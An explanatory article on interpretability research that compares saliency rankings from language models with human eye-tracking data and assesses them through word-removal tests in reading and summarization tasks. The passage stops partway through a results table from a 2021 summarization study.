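# Removing Model-Salient and Human-Gazed Words to Test Saliency Methods

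## What is compared, and why words are removed

Saliency methods give each word of an input text a saliency score for how much it mattered to a language model's output. Researchers use them because nobody can tell from a neural network's millions or billions of numerical weights why it produced one output rather than another. Researchers can make a comparable list for people with an eye tracker, which records where a person looks on a screen, by counting how often the person's gaze rested on each word. They can then check whether the two lists agree for the same text, and whether either one identifies the words the model needs. To check the latter, they usually run a removal test, in which they take the top-ranked words out of the text, run the model again and measure how much worse the output gets.

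Most comparisons of models with human gaze concern reading tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. *Analyzing Interpretability of Summarization Model with Eye-gaze Information* (Ikhwantri, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2024) instead compares models with people writing summaries. Ikhwantri's doctoral thesis, *Interpreting Reading and Writing Process of Neural Models using Eye-gaze Information* (2024), adds more data and further removal tests. Both works use BART, a network from 2020 in which an encoder processes the source text and a decoder produces the summary word by word. BART is small and old by present standards, but the logic of the comparison is the same for a larger model.

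One of the source texts is a short news item about the cost of living in Britain. For the thesis, Ikhwantri used a program to split it into eight segments, averaged the word scores in each segment, and ranked the segments once by BART's attention scores and once by how often people had looked at them. Rank 1 is the highest.

| Segment, in the order of the text | Rank by attention score | Rank by fixation count |
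|---|---|---|
| Families must find £31,300 more a year | 6 | 7 |
| Food and fuel prices climb at a 17-year record pace | 3 | 6 |
| Further price rises are coming | 5 | 1 |
| The Bank of England can hardly lower interest rates | 4 | 4 |
| The Bank struggles with inflation | 1 | 3 |
| Prices outrun pay, above all for nurses | 8 | 5 |
| Nurses suffer from government policy | 2 | 8 |
| Public-sector pay lags inflation; electricity costs more | 7 | 2 |

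Only the segment on inflation is among the top three in both columns. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, is about −0.19 here, which is no different from chance with eight segments. The mismatch could mean that BART and people summarize from different parts of the text, but it could also arise because attention scores are a poor guide to what BART used, or fixation counts to what people thought important.

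### Four ways to score a word

A network works on vectors, so each word first becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it. The gradient method measures how fast the model's score for an output would change if someone nudged that list slightly. Ikhwantri and colleagues write it as

$$\phi(x_i, y) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_y(X) \rVert_2$$

where $X$ is the whole input, $x_i$ the embedding of word $i$, and $f_y$ the model's score for the output $y$. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f_y(X)$ has one entry for every number in the embedding, and the norm, the length of that vector, condenses these into a single saliency score. One backward pass through the network yields the scores of all words at once. The weakness is that a gradient describes only very small changes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, point out that a feature can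 change a prediction a great deal and still have a gradient near zero, because the function is flat at that point. A classifier that is already almost certain a review is favourable may barely respond to a nudge of the word "superb", though its verdict would flip without the word.

Integrated gradients are a remedy for this. The method starts from a reference input $x'$, the baseline, often a vector of zeros, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

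$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

Here $i$ indexes the individual numbers in the input, and $g_i(\alpha)$ is the gradient of the model's score $f$ with respect to number $i$, taken at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $x'$ to $x$. The scores given by the integral add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over some 20 to 300 steps. How the difference is divided among the inputs depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take the function $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each input gets half the credit, while from (1, 0), $x_2$ gets all of it. Both results are correct, because each compares the point with a different baseline. For text, Ikhwantri also takes the norm over each word's embedding, as with the plain gradient. This discards the signs, and the word scores no longer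 add up to the difference.

Occlusion measures a word's importance without using gradients. It replaces the word with a neutral stand-in, runs the model again and records how far the model's score drops. This makes it a removal test on a single word. It can underrate redundant words. If a text contains both "soaring" and "climbing", and either is enough to support the prediction, hiding one of them doesn't lower the score, so occlusion rates both as unimportant.

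Attention weights require no extra computation, because the network already produces them. Before BART's decoder produces a word, it compares its current state with the encoder's vector for each position in the source, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to average the vectors. The thesis uses the weights from the decoder's last layer. A large weight on "inflation" need not mean that the word itself was decisive, because the encoder has already mixed information from the whole text into every position. Sarpong and Commey also mention experiments in which quite different attention weights led to the same or nearly the same prediction. Defenders of attention reply that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. That is fair, but its usefulness then has to be shown by some test other than looking at the weights.

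These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey summarize a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. "The model's ranking" therefore always depends on the method used to produce it, and the column in the table above might have looked quite different with integrated gradients.

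### What the eye tracker counts

An eye tracker records a series of screen coordinates with time stamps. In reading, the eye alternates between fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot and takes in what is there, and saccades, the fast jumps in between, when it takes in very little. Software finds the fixations by grouping points that are close together in space and time, then assigns the centre of each group to a word on the screen. A word's fixation count is the number of fixations that fall on it during a stated period, such as from the first keystroke of a summary to the last. This count depends on how the fixations are detected. Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026) note in *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading*, a survey of reading data, that the beginnings and ends of detected fixations can vary greatly with the algorithm and its thresholds.

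Using gaze to infer mental processing relies on the assumption, from Just and Carpenter's 1980 theory of reading, that the eye stays on a word for as long as the mind is processing it. But a fixation count ignores how long each fixation lasted. Readers also look longer at words that are merely hard to read, so longer processing doesn't necessarily mean a word is important. A high fixation count is therefore weak evidence, taken alone, that a word mattered to the reader.

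### Faithful or merely plausible

A saliency ranking could agree closely with a fixation ranking without reflecting how the model arrived at its output. In a 2020 paper on evaluating explanations of language models, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithful explanations, which reflect how the model actually arrived at its output, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. Ikhwantri cites 2018 work by Feng and colleagues in which saliency for reading comprehension models was high on punctuation and articles and low on content words. If those models did rely on commas, a faithful explanation had to highlight commas, and it would have matched no reader's gaze. Conversely, a rule that marks every noun and ignores the model might match the gaze rather well.

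Agreement with human gaze is therefore evidence only of plausibility. It would also be evidence of faithfulness if we already knew that the model uses the same words as people, but that is in dispute. Disagreement is also inconclusive, because it could result from either an unfaithful method or a model that works differently from people. Testing faithfulness requires changing the model's input.

### The logic of removal

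If a word was important to a prediction, the prediction should suffer without it. The ERASER benchmark, which DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020 for comparing explanations of text classifiers, turns this into two measures. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its prediction $y$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the top-k words, the $k$ words with the highest scores. Then

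$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words and the $r$ in the last formula is the text reduced to them. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because the model cannot do without the words, and a sufficiency value near zero, because it can do without everything else. The naming is a little awkward, in that a low sufficiency value means that the words suffice.

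Take the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", and let a classifier give it a probability of 0.92 of being favourable. All the numbers here are invented. With $k = 2$, the results might be these:

| Ranking | Top two words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency score | superb, acting | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
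| Fixation count | superb, thin | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Chance | plot, but | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The row for chance is the random baseline. It is needed because removing any words can make a sentence unnatural, which may affect the classifier whichever words are missing. A ranking is supported only if removing the words it selects causes a clearly larger drop than removing random words. Comprehensiveness can also be negative. If only "thin" were removed, the classifier would probably be more confident that the review is favourable, since that word counted against its verdict.

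The saliency and gaze rows test different claims. Removing the salient words tests whether the saliency method is faithful to this model. Removing the gazed words tests whether the model depends on the words people looked at, not whether any explanation of the model is correct. A large drop in the gaze row may also come entirely from removing "superb", which is on both lists. The drop would then reflect the overlap between the lists and wouldn't show whether the model depends on the words that only the reader focused on.

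### From one prediction to a summary

A classifier makes one prediction per text, whereas a summarization model makes one for each word it writes, and different source words may matter at each of these generation steps. For example, "inflation" in the source may be decisive when the model writes "inflation" in the summary and irrelevant three words later. The saliency scores for $n$ source words and $m$ summary words therefore form an $n$-by-$m$ matrix, with a row for each source word and a column for each generation step. In one set of texts that Ikhwantri and colleagues used, the sources average 867 words and the summaries are about 22 per cent as long, so the matrix for a single summary has about 165,000 scores.

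A fixation count for the whole session, by contrast, is one number per source word. To compare the two, one can reduce the matrix to a single column or divide the gaze record into one segment per written word. The method of reducing the matrix can change how words rank. Suppose one source word scores 0.9, 0 and 0 over three steps, and another scores 0.4 at each step. The first word ranks higher by the maximum (0.9 against 0.4) but lower by the mean (0.3 against 0.4). Ikhwantri and colleagues found that the maximum mostly gave higher correlations with gaze, and they attributed this to the mean understating words that matter strongly but briefly.

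The removal test has the same two versions. In whole-text removal, the experimenter ranks the source words once, removes the top $k$ and has the model write the summary from the rest. In per-step removal, the experimenter ranks the words again at each generation step and hides the top $k$, so a word hidden at one step returns at the next unless it ranks in the top $k$ again. With $k = 2$ and a ten-word summary, whole-text removal takes out the same two source words throughout, while per-step removal hides two at a time but may hide up to twenty different words over the ten steps.

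Decoding can be free or forced, which determines what the decoder sees of the summary so far. In free decoding, the model continues from its own earlier words, as it does in ordinary use. In forced decoding, the experimenter feeds it the human summary up to that point. If the human summary begins "Food prices rise", the decoder receives "Food prices" at the third step even if its own choices were "Inflation" and "hits", and it predicts only the next word. Ikhwantri uses forced decoding to compute the saliency matrix because it gives the matrix exactly as many columns as the human summary has words. The drawback in a removal test is that the human word replaces any wrong prediction before the next step, so errors cannot build up as they can in free decoding, where one bad early word can spoil everything after it.

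Finally, the 2024 studies score summaries with ROUGE, because a summary has no single probability that could fall from 0.92 to 0.35. ROUGE is a family of scores, introduced by Lin in 2004, that measure the overlap between a generated summary and a human one. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the human summary is "prices rise faster than wages" and the model's is "food prices rise faster". They share three words, which is three quarters of the model's text and three fifths of the human one. These fractions are usually combined by taking their harmonic mean, which gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.67. The ROUGE-2 score, calculated the same way from word pairs, is 0.57.

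The score doesn't measure meaning, so "wages rise faster than prices" would get a perfect ROUGE-1 against the same human summary. In removal tests, ROUGE can also miss changes in the model's output, because it compares each output with a human summary, whereas comprehensiveness compares the model's output before and after removal. If BART's original summary had little in common with the human one, removing words from the input can change every word of BART's summary and barely change the score. A ROUGE curve can therefore be flat even if the model depended heavily on the removed words.

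## What gaze records, and how it ranks words in reading tasks

The simplest removal tests use reading tasks with one prediction per text. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* and included a ranking from human gaze. Their gaze data came from ZuCo, a public dataset recorded while twelve native English speakers read single sentences on a screen. The readers judged the sentiment of 400 sentences from film reviews and looked for a relation, such as that between a person and an employer, in 407 sentences from Wikipedia. For each word, Brandl and colleagues added up the time each reader's eyes rested on it and averaged the totals across readers.

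### Putting the important words back first

Brandl and colleagues compared this human ranking with several others. One came from E-Z Reader, a psychological model that simulates how long a typical reader looks at each word, based on features such as the word's frequency and predictability but nothing about the task. Another used only word frequency in the British National Corpus. For three pre-trained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5, they computed attention flow, which treats the attention weights in successive layers as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow through the whole network from each word. They also trained two small networks from scratch on each task, a convolutional network (CNN) and a shallow self-attention network, and scored the words by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score back layer by layer until every input word has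 a share.

The test itself reverses the usual removal. It starts without the words of the sentence and adds them in order of rank, the most important first, while a BERT classifier fine-tuned on the task gives a probability for the correct label at each step. If $r_k$ stands for the top $k$ words of a sentence with $n$ words, the area under the resulting curve is roughly

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(y \mid r_k)$$

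A large area means a low sufficiency value on average over all $k$, so a few words from the top of the list bring the classifier close to the right answer.

The two small networks ranked words best in both tasks, ahead of attention flow from any of the large models. Ranking words by corpus frequency did worse than ranking them at random. Human gaze did about as well as E-Z Reader in the sentiment task and came directly behind the small networks in the relation task. Brandl and colleagues plot the curves without stating the areas, so the sizes of these gaps are hard to judge.

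The kinds of words ranked first may explain this. In the sentiment task, the CNN's ranking more often began with an adjective, while the other rankings tended to begin with nouns. In the relation task, proper nouns most often came first in all the rankings. Both a person and a classifier need the names to identify somebody's employer.

The table gives the Spearman correlation of each ranking with human fixation times, together with the entropy of the scores.

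| Ranking | Correlation with gaze, sentiment | Correlation with gaze, relations | Entropy in bits, sentiment | Entropy in bits, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gaze | – | – | 3.44 | 3.38 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.65 | 0.51 | 3.44 | 3.46 |
| Rarity in the corpus | 0.66 | 0.41 | 3.40 | 3.39 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.62 | 0.56 | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Shallow self-attention | 0.39 | 0.31 | 2.16 | 1.81 |
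| CNN | 0.27 | 0.14 | 2.93 | 2.98 |

The two rankings that resembled human gaze least were therefore the most useful to BERT, even though Brandl and colleagues had tuned the CNN's relevance scores to match gaze as closely as possible.

Entropy measures how widely a method spreads its scores. It is $-\sum_i s_i \log_2 s_i$, where the scores $s_i$ are scaled to sum to 1. An even spread over all the words would give 4.09 bits here. The human scores have an entropy of 3.44 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about eleven words, compared with 2.16 bits, or four to five words, for the shallow self-attention network. Brandl and colleagues conclude that sparser (lower-entropy) scores are more faithful, and they suggest that sparsity "might explain" the success of the small networks.

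Sparsity can't have caused that success directly, because the test uses only the order of the words. If three words have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, squaring and rescaling them gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. This lowers the entropy from 1.49 to 1.23 bits but leaves the order, and therefore the curve, unchanged. (Sparsity would matter if the test removed a fixed share of the total score instead of a fixed number of words.) A more likely explanation, which Brandl and colleagues also mention, is that the small networks had learned only the task. Relevance propagation also starts from the score for a label, whereas attention flow describes how information could move through BERT regardless of the label.

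It is also doubtful whether the experiment measures faithfulness. The CNN's relevance scores explain the CNN, but the test measures how BERT responds to the words. A good result shows that the CNN found words that also help another classifier find the answer. The test comes close to checking an explanation against its own model only for BERT's attention flow, and that result counts against attention flow. Using the correct label causes another problem, because the fine-tuned BERT models got about a quarter of the examples wrong. In those cases, a ranking does well by picking words that point to the right answer, even if BERT relied on others.

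### Hiding what people looked at

In the undergraduate thesis *Human Eye-Tracking for Driving Explainability in DocVQA*, from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, Llopart Enajas (2025) tested gaze by keeping or deleting regions of scanned documents. Thirty people answered questions about 40 documents while an eye tracker recorded them. Llopart Enajas then mapped the words that at least a set share of the participants had looked at, and gave altered documents to VT5, a model that reads a page's text, layout and image. One version showed only the mapped regions on a black page, and another blacked out those regions and left the rest. The hidden words were removed from the model's text input as well as from the image. The answer stayed visible in every version.

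| What the model received | Accuracy | Similarity to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 70.7% | 0.841 |
| Only what people looked at, and the answer | 70.7% | 0.878 |
| Everything except what people looked at, and the answer | 46.3% | 0.605 |

The similarity score gives partial credit for answers that differ from the correct one by a few characters. With about forty questions, the drop from 70.7% to 46.3% is about ten answers. Llopart Enajas concludes that the regions people looked at are sufficient and necessary for the model.

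"Necessary" is too strong when the model still answers almost half of the questions. The experiment also lacks a random baseline that hides other regions of the same size. People searching for an answer look at the words around it, which on an invoice show whether a number is a total or a date. Hiding any text near the answer might do the same damage, whether or not anyone had looked at it. The result for the gazed regions alone is open to a similar doubt, because blacking out the rest of the page leaves few wrong answers to choose from, while the right one is always visible. A better control would hide or keep regions of equal size at the same distance from the answer.

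The thesis is still useful for comparing correlation with removal. On whole documents, VT5's attention scores correlated with gaze at only 0.18 when the model answered correctly, and the top five words of the two rankings overlapped by 19%. Despite this weak agreement, the model lost about a third of its correct answers when the gazed words were removed. The correlation rose to 0.71 when the model saw only the gazed regions. Llopart Enajas takes this as a sign that the model can follow a human strategy, but much of the rise results from the test's design, since the model cannot attend to words that were deleted because few people looked at them.

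### What makes the eye stop

E-Z Reader equalled human gaze in the sentiment test without any information about sentiment, so much of a gaze ranking must come from something other than importance for the task. Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021), in *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*, give figures for two of the likely causes, word length and word frequency. They used ZuCo and GECO, a collection of gaze data from 14 people who read a whole Agatha Christie novel. To score words for BERT, they hid each word of a sentence in turn and took the gradient of BERT's score for the hidden word with respect to every other word. They then summed the magnitudes of each word's gradients. The table gives the average Spearman correlations within sentences.

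| Correlation between | GECO | ZuCo |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation time and BERT saliency | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Fixation time and word length | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| BERT saliency and word length | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Fixation time and word frequency | −0.36 | −0.52 |
| BERT saliency and word frequency | −0.48 | −0.65 |

Word length predicts gaze better than BERT's saliency does. Because length also correlates with the saliency scores, the agreement between gaze and saliency may partly reflect nothing more than long words ranking high in both. A partial correlation estimates what remains once length is held constant. With $g$ for gaze, $s$ for saliency and $l$ for length, it is

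$$r_{gs \cdot l} = \frac{r_{gs} - r_{gl}\,r_{sl}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{gl}^2)(1 - r_{sl}^2)}}$$

For ZuCo this gives about 0.31 instead of 0.68, and for GECO about 0.17 instead of 0.54. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over many sentences, but it suggests that more than half of the apparent agreement comes from length. Hollenstein and Beinborn conclude that saliency is cognitively more plausible than attention, whose last-layer weights correlated with gaze at only 0.11 to 0.18 for BERT. They may well be right, but the high correlations between saliency and gaze are weak evidence that people and BERT find the same words important.

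Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, had models perform the same tasks as the ZuCo readers and took the gradient for the correct label. In the sentiment task, the gradient scores had a correlation of 0.61 with gaze for fine-tuned BERT and 0.24 for BERT with random weights. In the relation task, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.08. Training therefore accounts for most of the agreement, but not all of it. A probable reason for the rest is that Wu and colleagues add up the scores of the pieces into which BERT splits a word, and long words tend to have more pieces.

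de Langis and Kang (2023), in *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles from Eye Tracking, Annotations, and Language Models*, compared such mechanical influences with one that they had created on purpose. They told 20 readers that a set of ten short texts would all be, say, polite, and then slipped in two impolite ones. Their idea was that surprised readers would look longer at the words that made a text impolite. Other readers saw the same texts where they expected them. A regression then predicted how long the eyes stayed on a word or a short group of words. Length had a $t$ value (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) of 31.9 and frequency one of −18.2, against 2.4 for surprise. These values are not effect sizes, and the rarity of surprising texts makes the last effect harder to detect. Even so, surprise about style was a faint signal among much clearer ones.

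Experienced readers also often skip words that they can guess from the context. Repeated words are easier to process too, so readers spend less time on a name the fifth time it appears in a story, even though the story may be about that person. In Hollenstein and Beinborn's work, BERT received each sentence separately, so mentions in earlier sentences could not make a name easier to process.

A skipped word may still have been read. De Langis and Kang point out that a reader takes in about 21 characters around the point of fixation, so many short words are never fixated. In "not a good film", a reader may see "not" while looking at "good". The gaze ranking would then put "good" at the top and "not" at the bottom, and a test that removed the top word would leave in "not", the word that makes the verdict negative. To avoid this, de Langis and Kang joined each very common word to its nearest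 neighbour and measured gaze for the group. Gaze also doesn't record what a reader recalls without looking back at the text.

### Which measure, whose eyes and which line

Researchers can rank words differently from the same gaze recording, depending on which measure they use. First fixation duration is how long the eye rests on a word the first time, so it is sensitive to early processing such as recognizing the word. Total fixation time, or dwell time, adds up all fixations on the word, including those made when the reader comes back to it. Rereading time includes only those later fixations. In the data of de Langis and Kang, fixation count and dwell time correlated at 0.93, so findings about one mostly apply to the other. Scores based on first fixation duration and scores based on dwell time correlated at only 0.08, so findings about dwell time don't extend to first fixations. With 20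 readers and 90 short texts, some of this mismatch is noise, but a removal test based on first fixation duration would probably delete different words than one based on fixation count.

People also differ from one another. Wu and colleagues obtained their correlation of 0.61 between BERT and gaze after averaging over the readers. When they correlated BERT with one reader at a time, the average was 0.41. The gap between the two figures allows an estimate of how well the readers agreed. If $r$ is the average correlation with single readers, $N$ their number and $\rho$ the average correlation between two of them, then

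$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{r\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{1 + (N-1)\rho}}$$

With a pooled value of 0.61, an $r$ of 0.41 and twelve readers, $\rho$ is about 0.4. This is only an approximation, because it treats rank correlations like ordinary ones and all readers as equally noisy. Still, two people who read the same review for the same purpose seem to agree only loosely on where to look. An average over twelve readers is much more stable, while a test that chooses words from one person's gaze will delete many words that it would have kept if it had used another person's. Choosing more accurate readers would not obviously help, because Wu and colleagues found no pattern linking a reader's accuracy in the task to agreement with BERT.

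The task also changes gaze, though less than one might expect. ZuCo contains 48 sentences that people read both normally and while looking for relations. Brandl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the two sets of fixation times. BERT's attention flow matched fixation times from normal reading (a correlation of 0.69) better than those from reading for relations (0.62).

Eye trackers also make recording errors. They may place the gaze slightly too high or too low, often because the person has moved since the calibration. A small sideways error shifts a fixation to the next word in the same phrase, but a vertical error of the same size can shift it to another line, where the word may be unrelated to what the person was reading. Ikhwantri corrected vertical errors in eye-tracking data for summarization with a procedure based on 2012 work by Mishra, Carl and Bhattacharyya. Such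 corrections generally rely on the fact that people read along a line, so a row of fixations running between two lines can be moved to the one it fits best. de Langis and Kang tried to prevent errors with a chin rest and wide line spacing, but still lost six people to calibration problems. Llopart Enajas credited every word within a fixed distance of a fixation, which makes small errors less harmful but also credits nearby words that nobody looked at.

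Errors of this kind bias a removal test, even though they do not favour any conclusion about the reader. They replace some of the words people looked at with more or less arbitrary ones, which moves the effect of removing gazed words towards the random baseline. The model then appears to depend less on the words people looked at than it really does.

### Words people look at and words people mark

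Researchers could ask people which words matter instead of tracking their eyes. De Langis and Kang compared the two approaches using texts in which three annotators had already highlighted the words that contributed to style, and the two sets of words differed considerably. In "Thank you for your kind comment", the annotators marked "thank you", while readers' eyes went to "your kind comment". "Please" didn't reliably attract readers' gaze. The annotators chose proportionally more adjectives, while the words identified by gaze included proportionally more verbs and adverbs. Readers also spent a long time on names, user names and film titles, which are neither polite nor impolite.

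To measure the overlap, de Langis and Kang took the top-scoring half of the words on each list and divided the number of words in both halves by the number in at least one. Gaze had an overlap of 0.26 to 0.31 with both the annotators' list and a list made from BERT by integrated gradients. This is no higher than the 0.33 expected by chance, since two random halves would share a quarter of all words and cover three quarters between them. The scores themselves hardly correlated either; the correlation between dwell time and human marking was about −0.01. De Langis and Kang nonetheless take the overlap as a sign that gaze partly agrees with each list and could serve as a bridge between human and machine views of a text.

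Ranking words by gaze thus gives a different result from ranking them by people's opinions, at least for style. Removing the words that readers looked at doesn't test whether a model relies on the words that people consider important. Testing that would require a separate condition that removes the words people marked. Unlike marking, eye tracking records reading as it happens, before the reader has thought about what ought to count.

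### Observing a reader and intervening on a model

A removal test is a causal experiment on the model. Only the text changes, so any change in the output must come from that. Gaze data record where people looked while all the words were present, so they don't show what those people would have concluded if some words had been removed. A fixation count is therefore comparable to a model's attention weight, which also records normal processing and doesn't show the effect of removing a word.

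To treat both sides alike, one would have to delete words for people too. If $h(y \mid x)$ is the share of readers who reach the judgement $y$ after reading the text $x$, the human version of comprehensiveness would be

$$h(y \mid x) - h(y \mid x \setminus r)$$

Measuring it requires different readers for the two versions, because someone who has seen the full text cannot forget it. None of the gaze studies above made this comparison. De Langis and Kang changed what their readers expected but did not change the words. Their experiment can show that surprise alters gaze, but not that a word with many fixations altered anyone's judgement.

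Even the direction of cause and effect is uncertain, because a person may look at a word and be persuaded by it, or reach a verdict first and then look back to confirm it. Llopart Enajas separated the fixations before the first keystroke of an answer from those made during typing, which shows their order but not what they contributed to the answer. It is harder to tell what fixations contribute when people write a longer text, since they also look at the source to find their place or check a phrase.

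Some researchers have asked whether models that agree more with human gaze also perform better. Ikhwantri compared four interpretation methods on three kinds of network, using ZuCo and MQA-RC, a collection of gaze recordings from people answering questions about film plots. For each text, Ikhwantri measured the distance between the distributions of saliency scores and gaze, then checked whether the model did better on texts where the distance was small. The results varied with the task, the method and the network. Wu and colleagues found that RoBERTa and the larger version of BERT were more accurate than the basic BERT but agreed less with gaze.

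Newer models show the same split in a task with images. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, trained a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on reasoning steps tied to places in an image. The places came from 7,109 recordings of people reading charts, counting objects or searching a scene. One version of the training material had a reasoning step for every human fixation. In another, the model that wrote the material could use fixations as suggestions, leaving some out and adding other places. Training on every fixation gave a closer match with human gaze (1.04 against 0.84 bits per fixation) but lower accuracy (55.9% against 65.3%). The bits measure how much better the model's chosen places predict where people look than a uniform guess does. Training on fixations shuffled between images reduced the match to 0.01 bits but left accuracy almost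 unchanged, at 55.8%.

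## Removing source words at each generation step: the 2021 summarization study

The removal tests on reading tasks needed only one ranking per text. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, instead tested saliency methods at each generation step of a summary. Ikhwantri and colleagues later adopted this study's per-step removal.

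Xu and Durrett used versions of BART fine-tuned on two collections of news articles, XSum and CNN/DM. XSum's one-sentence summaries rephrase the article freely, while CNN/DM's summaries are longer and stay closer to the article's wording. One XSum article is about London's mayoral election, and BART's summary of it begins "David Cameron has urged Londoners to vote for the Conservatives".

### Which words need the source

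Before ranking any source words, Xu and Durrett checked whether BART needed the source at all. They let the full model write its summary. Then, for each token (a word or a piece of one), they gave the summary up to that point to three versions of BART:

- the summarizer with the article;
- the same summarizer without the article;
- BART as it was before fine-tuning on summaries, also without the article.

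Each version gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To compare two versions with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, Xu and Durrett added up the differences:

$$D(P,Q) = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The distance is 0 if the two versions agree completely and 2 if they share no possible tokens. At 0.5, a quarter of the probability has moved to other tokens. Each token falls into one of four categories, based on how far each of the two versions without the article is from the full summarizer. In the table, "agrees" means a distance below 0.5. "Disagrees" means a distance of at least 0.5 in the first row and at least 1.5 in the last two.

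| Category | Summarizer without the article | BART before fine-tuning | Share of tokens in XSum | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the source | disagrees | disagrees | 69.6% | "Cameron" after "David" |
| General language | agrees | agrees | 17.6% | "Obama" after "Barack" |
| Pre-training | disagrees | agrees | 2.5% | "Jenner" after "Kylie" |
| Fine-tuning | agrees | disagrees | 2.1% | "from" after "letters" |

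About 8% of tokens fall between the categories. Prepositions and determiners such as "the" make up half of the general-language tokens, and the rest include many names and set phrases that anyone could complete.

The two small categories seem to reflect memorization. "Jenner" comes from a CNN/DM article about a woman who wanted to look like Kylie Jenner. Without the article as input, BART gave the name a probability of 0.99 before fine-tuning, whereas the fine-tuned summarizer predicted "Minogue". Xu and Durrett suspected that BART's original training data included some CNN/DM articles. They couldn't verify exactly what BART was trained on, but they found 4.46% of the CNN/DM test examples in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages used to train similar models. The fine-tuning category contains stock phrases from the summaries. About 0.5% of XSum's summaries start with the same announcement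 of a series of letters from African journalists, so the summarizer can continue the phrase without any article.

The second column is the relevant one for a removal test, because such a test runs the fine-tuned summarizer. That column shows agreement for the general-language and fine-tuning categories, which together make up about a fifth of the tokens. Removing the entire article hardly changes the predictions for these tokens.

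This doesn't prove that BART ignored the article when it had one. It may have used the article to predict a word that it could also have predicted without it, so Xu and Durrett call the preceding part of the summary a sufficient input, though perhaps not a necessary one. The summarizer also wasn't trained to work without an article. As a check, they fine-tuned another copy of BART to write summaries from empty sources. Its top prediction matched that of the summarizer without the article in 55% of cases, which they consider fairly high. The figure is hard to judge, because both models can only guess the words that depend on the source.

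When a token depends on the article, a single sentence often contains enough information to predict it. Xu and Durrett gave the summarizer one sentence of the article at a time and recorded the highest probability it assigned to the token. The median was 0.96 in XSum. In CNN/DM, where BART often copies, even the lower quartile was 0.95.

### The procedure

The removal test uses only tokens from the category that needs the source. It runs as follows:

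1. Run the summarizer on the whole article and keep the summary it writes.
2. Choose a token of this summary and give the summarizer the article together with all the summary tokens before the chosen one.
3. Use a saliency method to score every source token for its importance to the chosen token.
4. Rank the source tokens by score and select the top $n$. In the version with sentences, rank the sentences, for most methods by the average score of their tokens.
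5. Run the summarizer with only the selected tokens or sentences as its source, and note the probability of the chosen token.
6. Run it again with everything except the selection, and note the probability again. Mask tokens replace removed tokens, while removed sentences disappear entirely.
7. Restore the article and return to step 2 for the next token.

Step 5 tests sufficiency, and step 6 tests comprehensiveness. Xu and Durrett measured the loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token. The loss is 0 when $p$ is 1, 0.92 when $p$ is 0.40 and 4.61 when $p$ is 0.01. A good ranking gives a low loss when the summarizer receives only the selection and a high loss when the selection is missing.

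The slides for Xu and Durrett's talk show step 5 for "Cameron". When the summary so far is "David" and the source is only "prime" or "prime minister", BART gives "Cameron" a probability above 0.95. The probability is 0.08 when the source is "he talked to".

The summary generated so far stays fixed when source words are removed, as in forced decoding, except that BART wrote it rather than a person. Each measurement therefore concerns a single decision. Because BART also chose the token being scored, the loss directly measures how much removal changes BART's behaviour. The later gaze studies measured ROUGE instead, so they lack this advantage.

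Xu and Durrett selected the highest-scoring tokens along with their neighbours, and counted both towards $n$. They included neighbours because BART splits "Burberry" into "Bur" and "berry", and if only "Bur" were masked, "berry" would still reveal the name. In "Burberry bets on new branding", if "Bur" and "new" score highest and $n = 4$, the selection is "Bur" and "new", chosen for their scores, and "berry" and "on", chosen as neighbours.

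### How the methods compared

Xu and Durrett tested occlusion, attention from the last layer, integrated gradients and the input gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the input values instead of taking its length. For comparison, they selected tokens at random or took the first ones in the article. The table gives the average loss for XSum. The loss was 4.61 with no source and 0.92 with the whole article.

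| Ranking | Only 1 token shown | Only 16 tokens shown | 1 token removed | 16 tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.43 | 3.52 | 1.06 | 2.89 |
| Start of the article | 4.44 | 3.01 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Occlusion | 4.28 | 2.23 | 1.30 | 2.98 |
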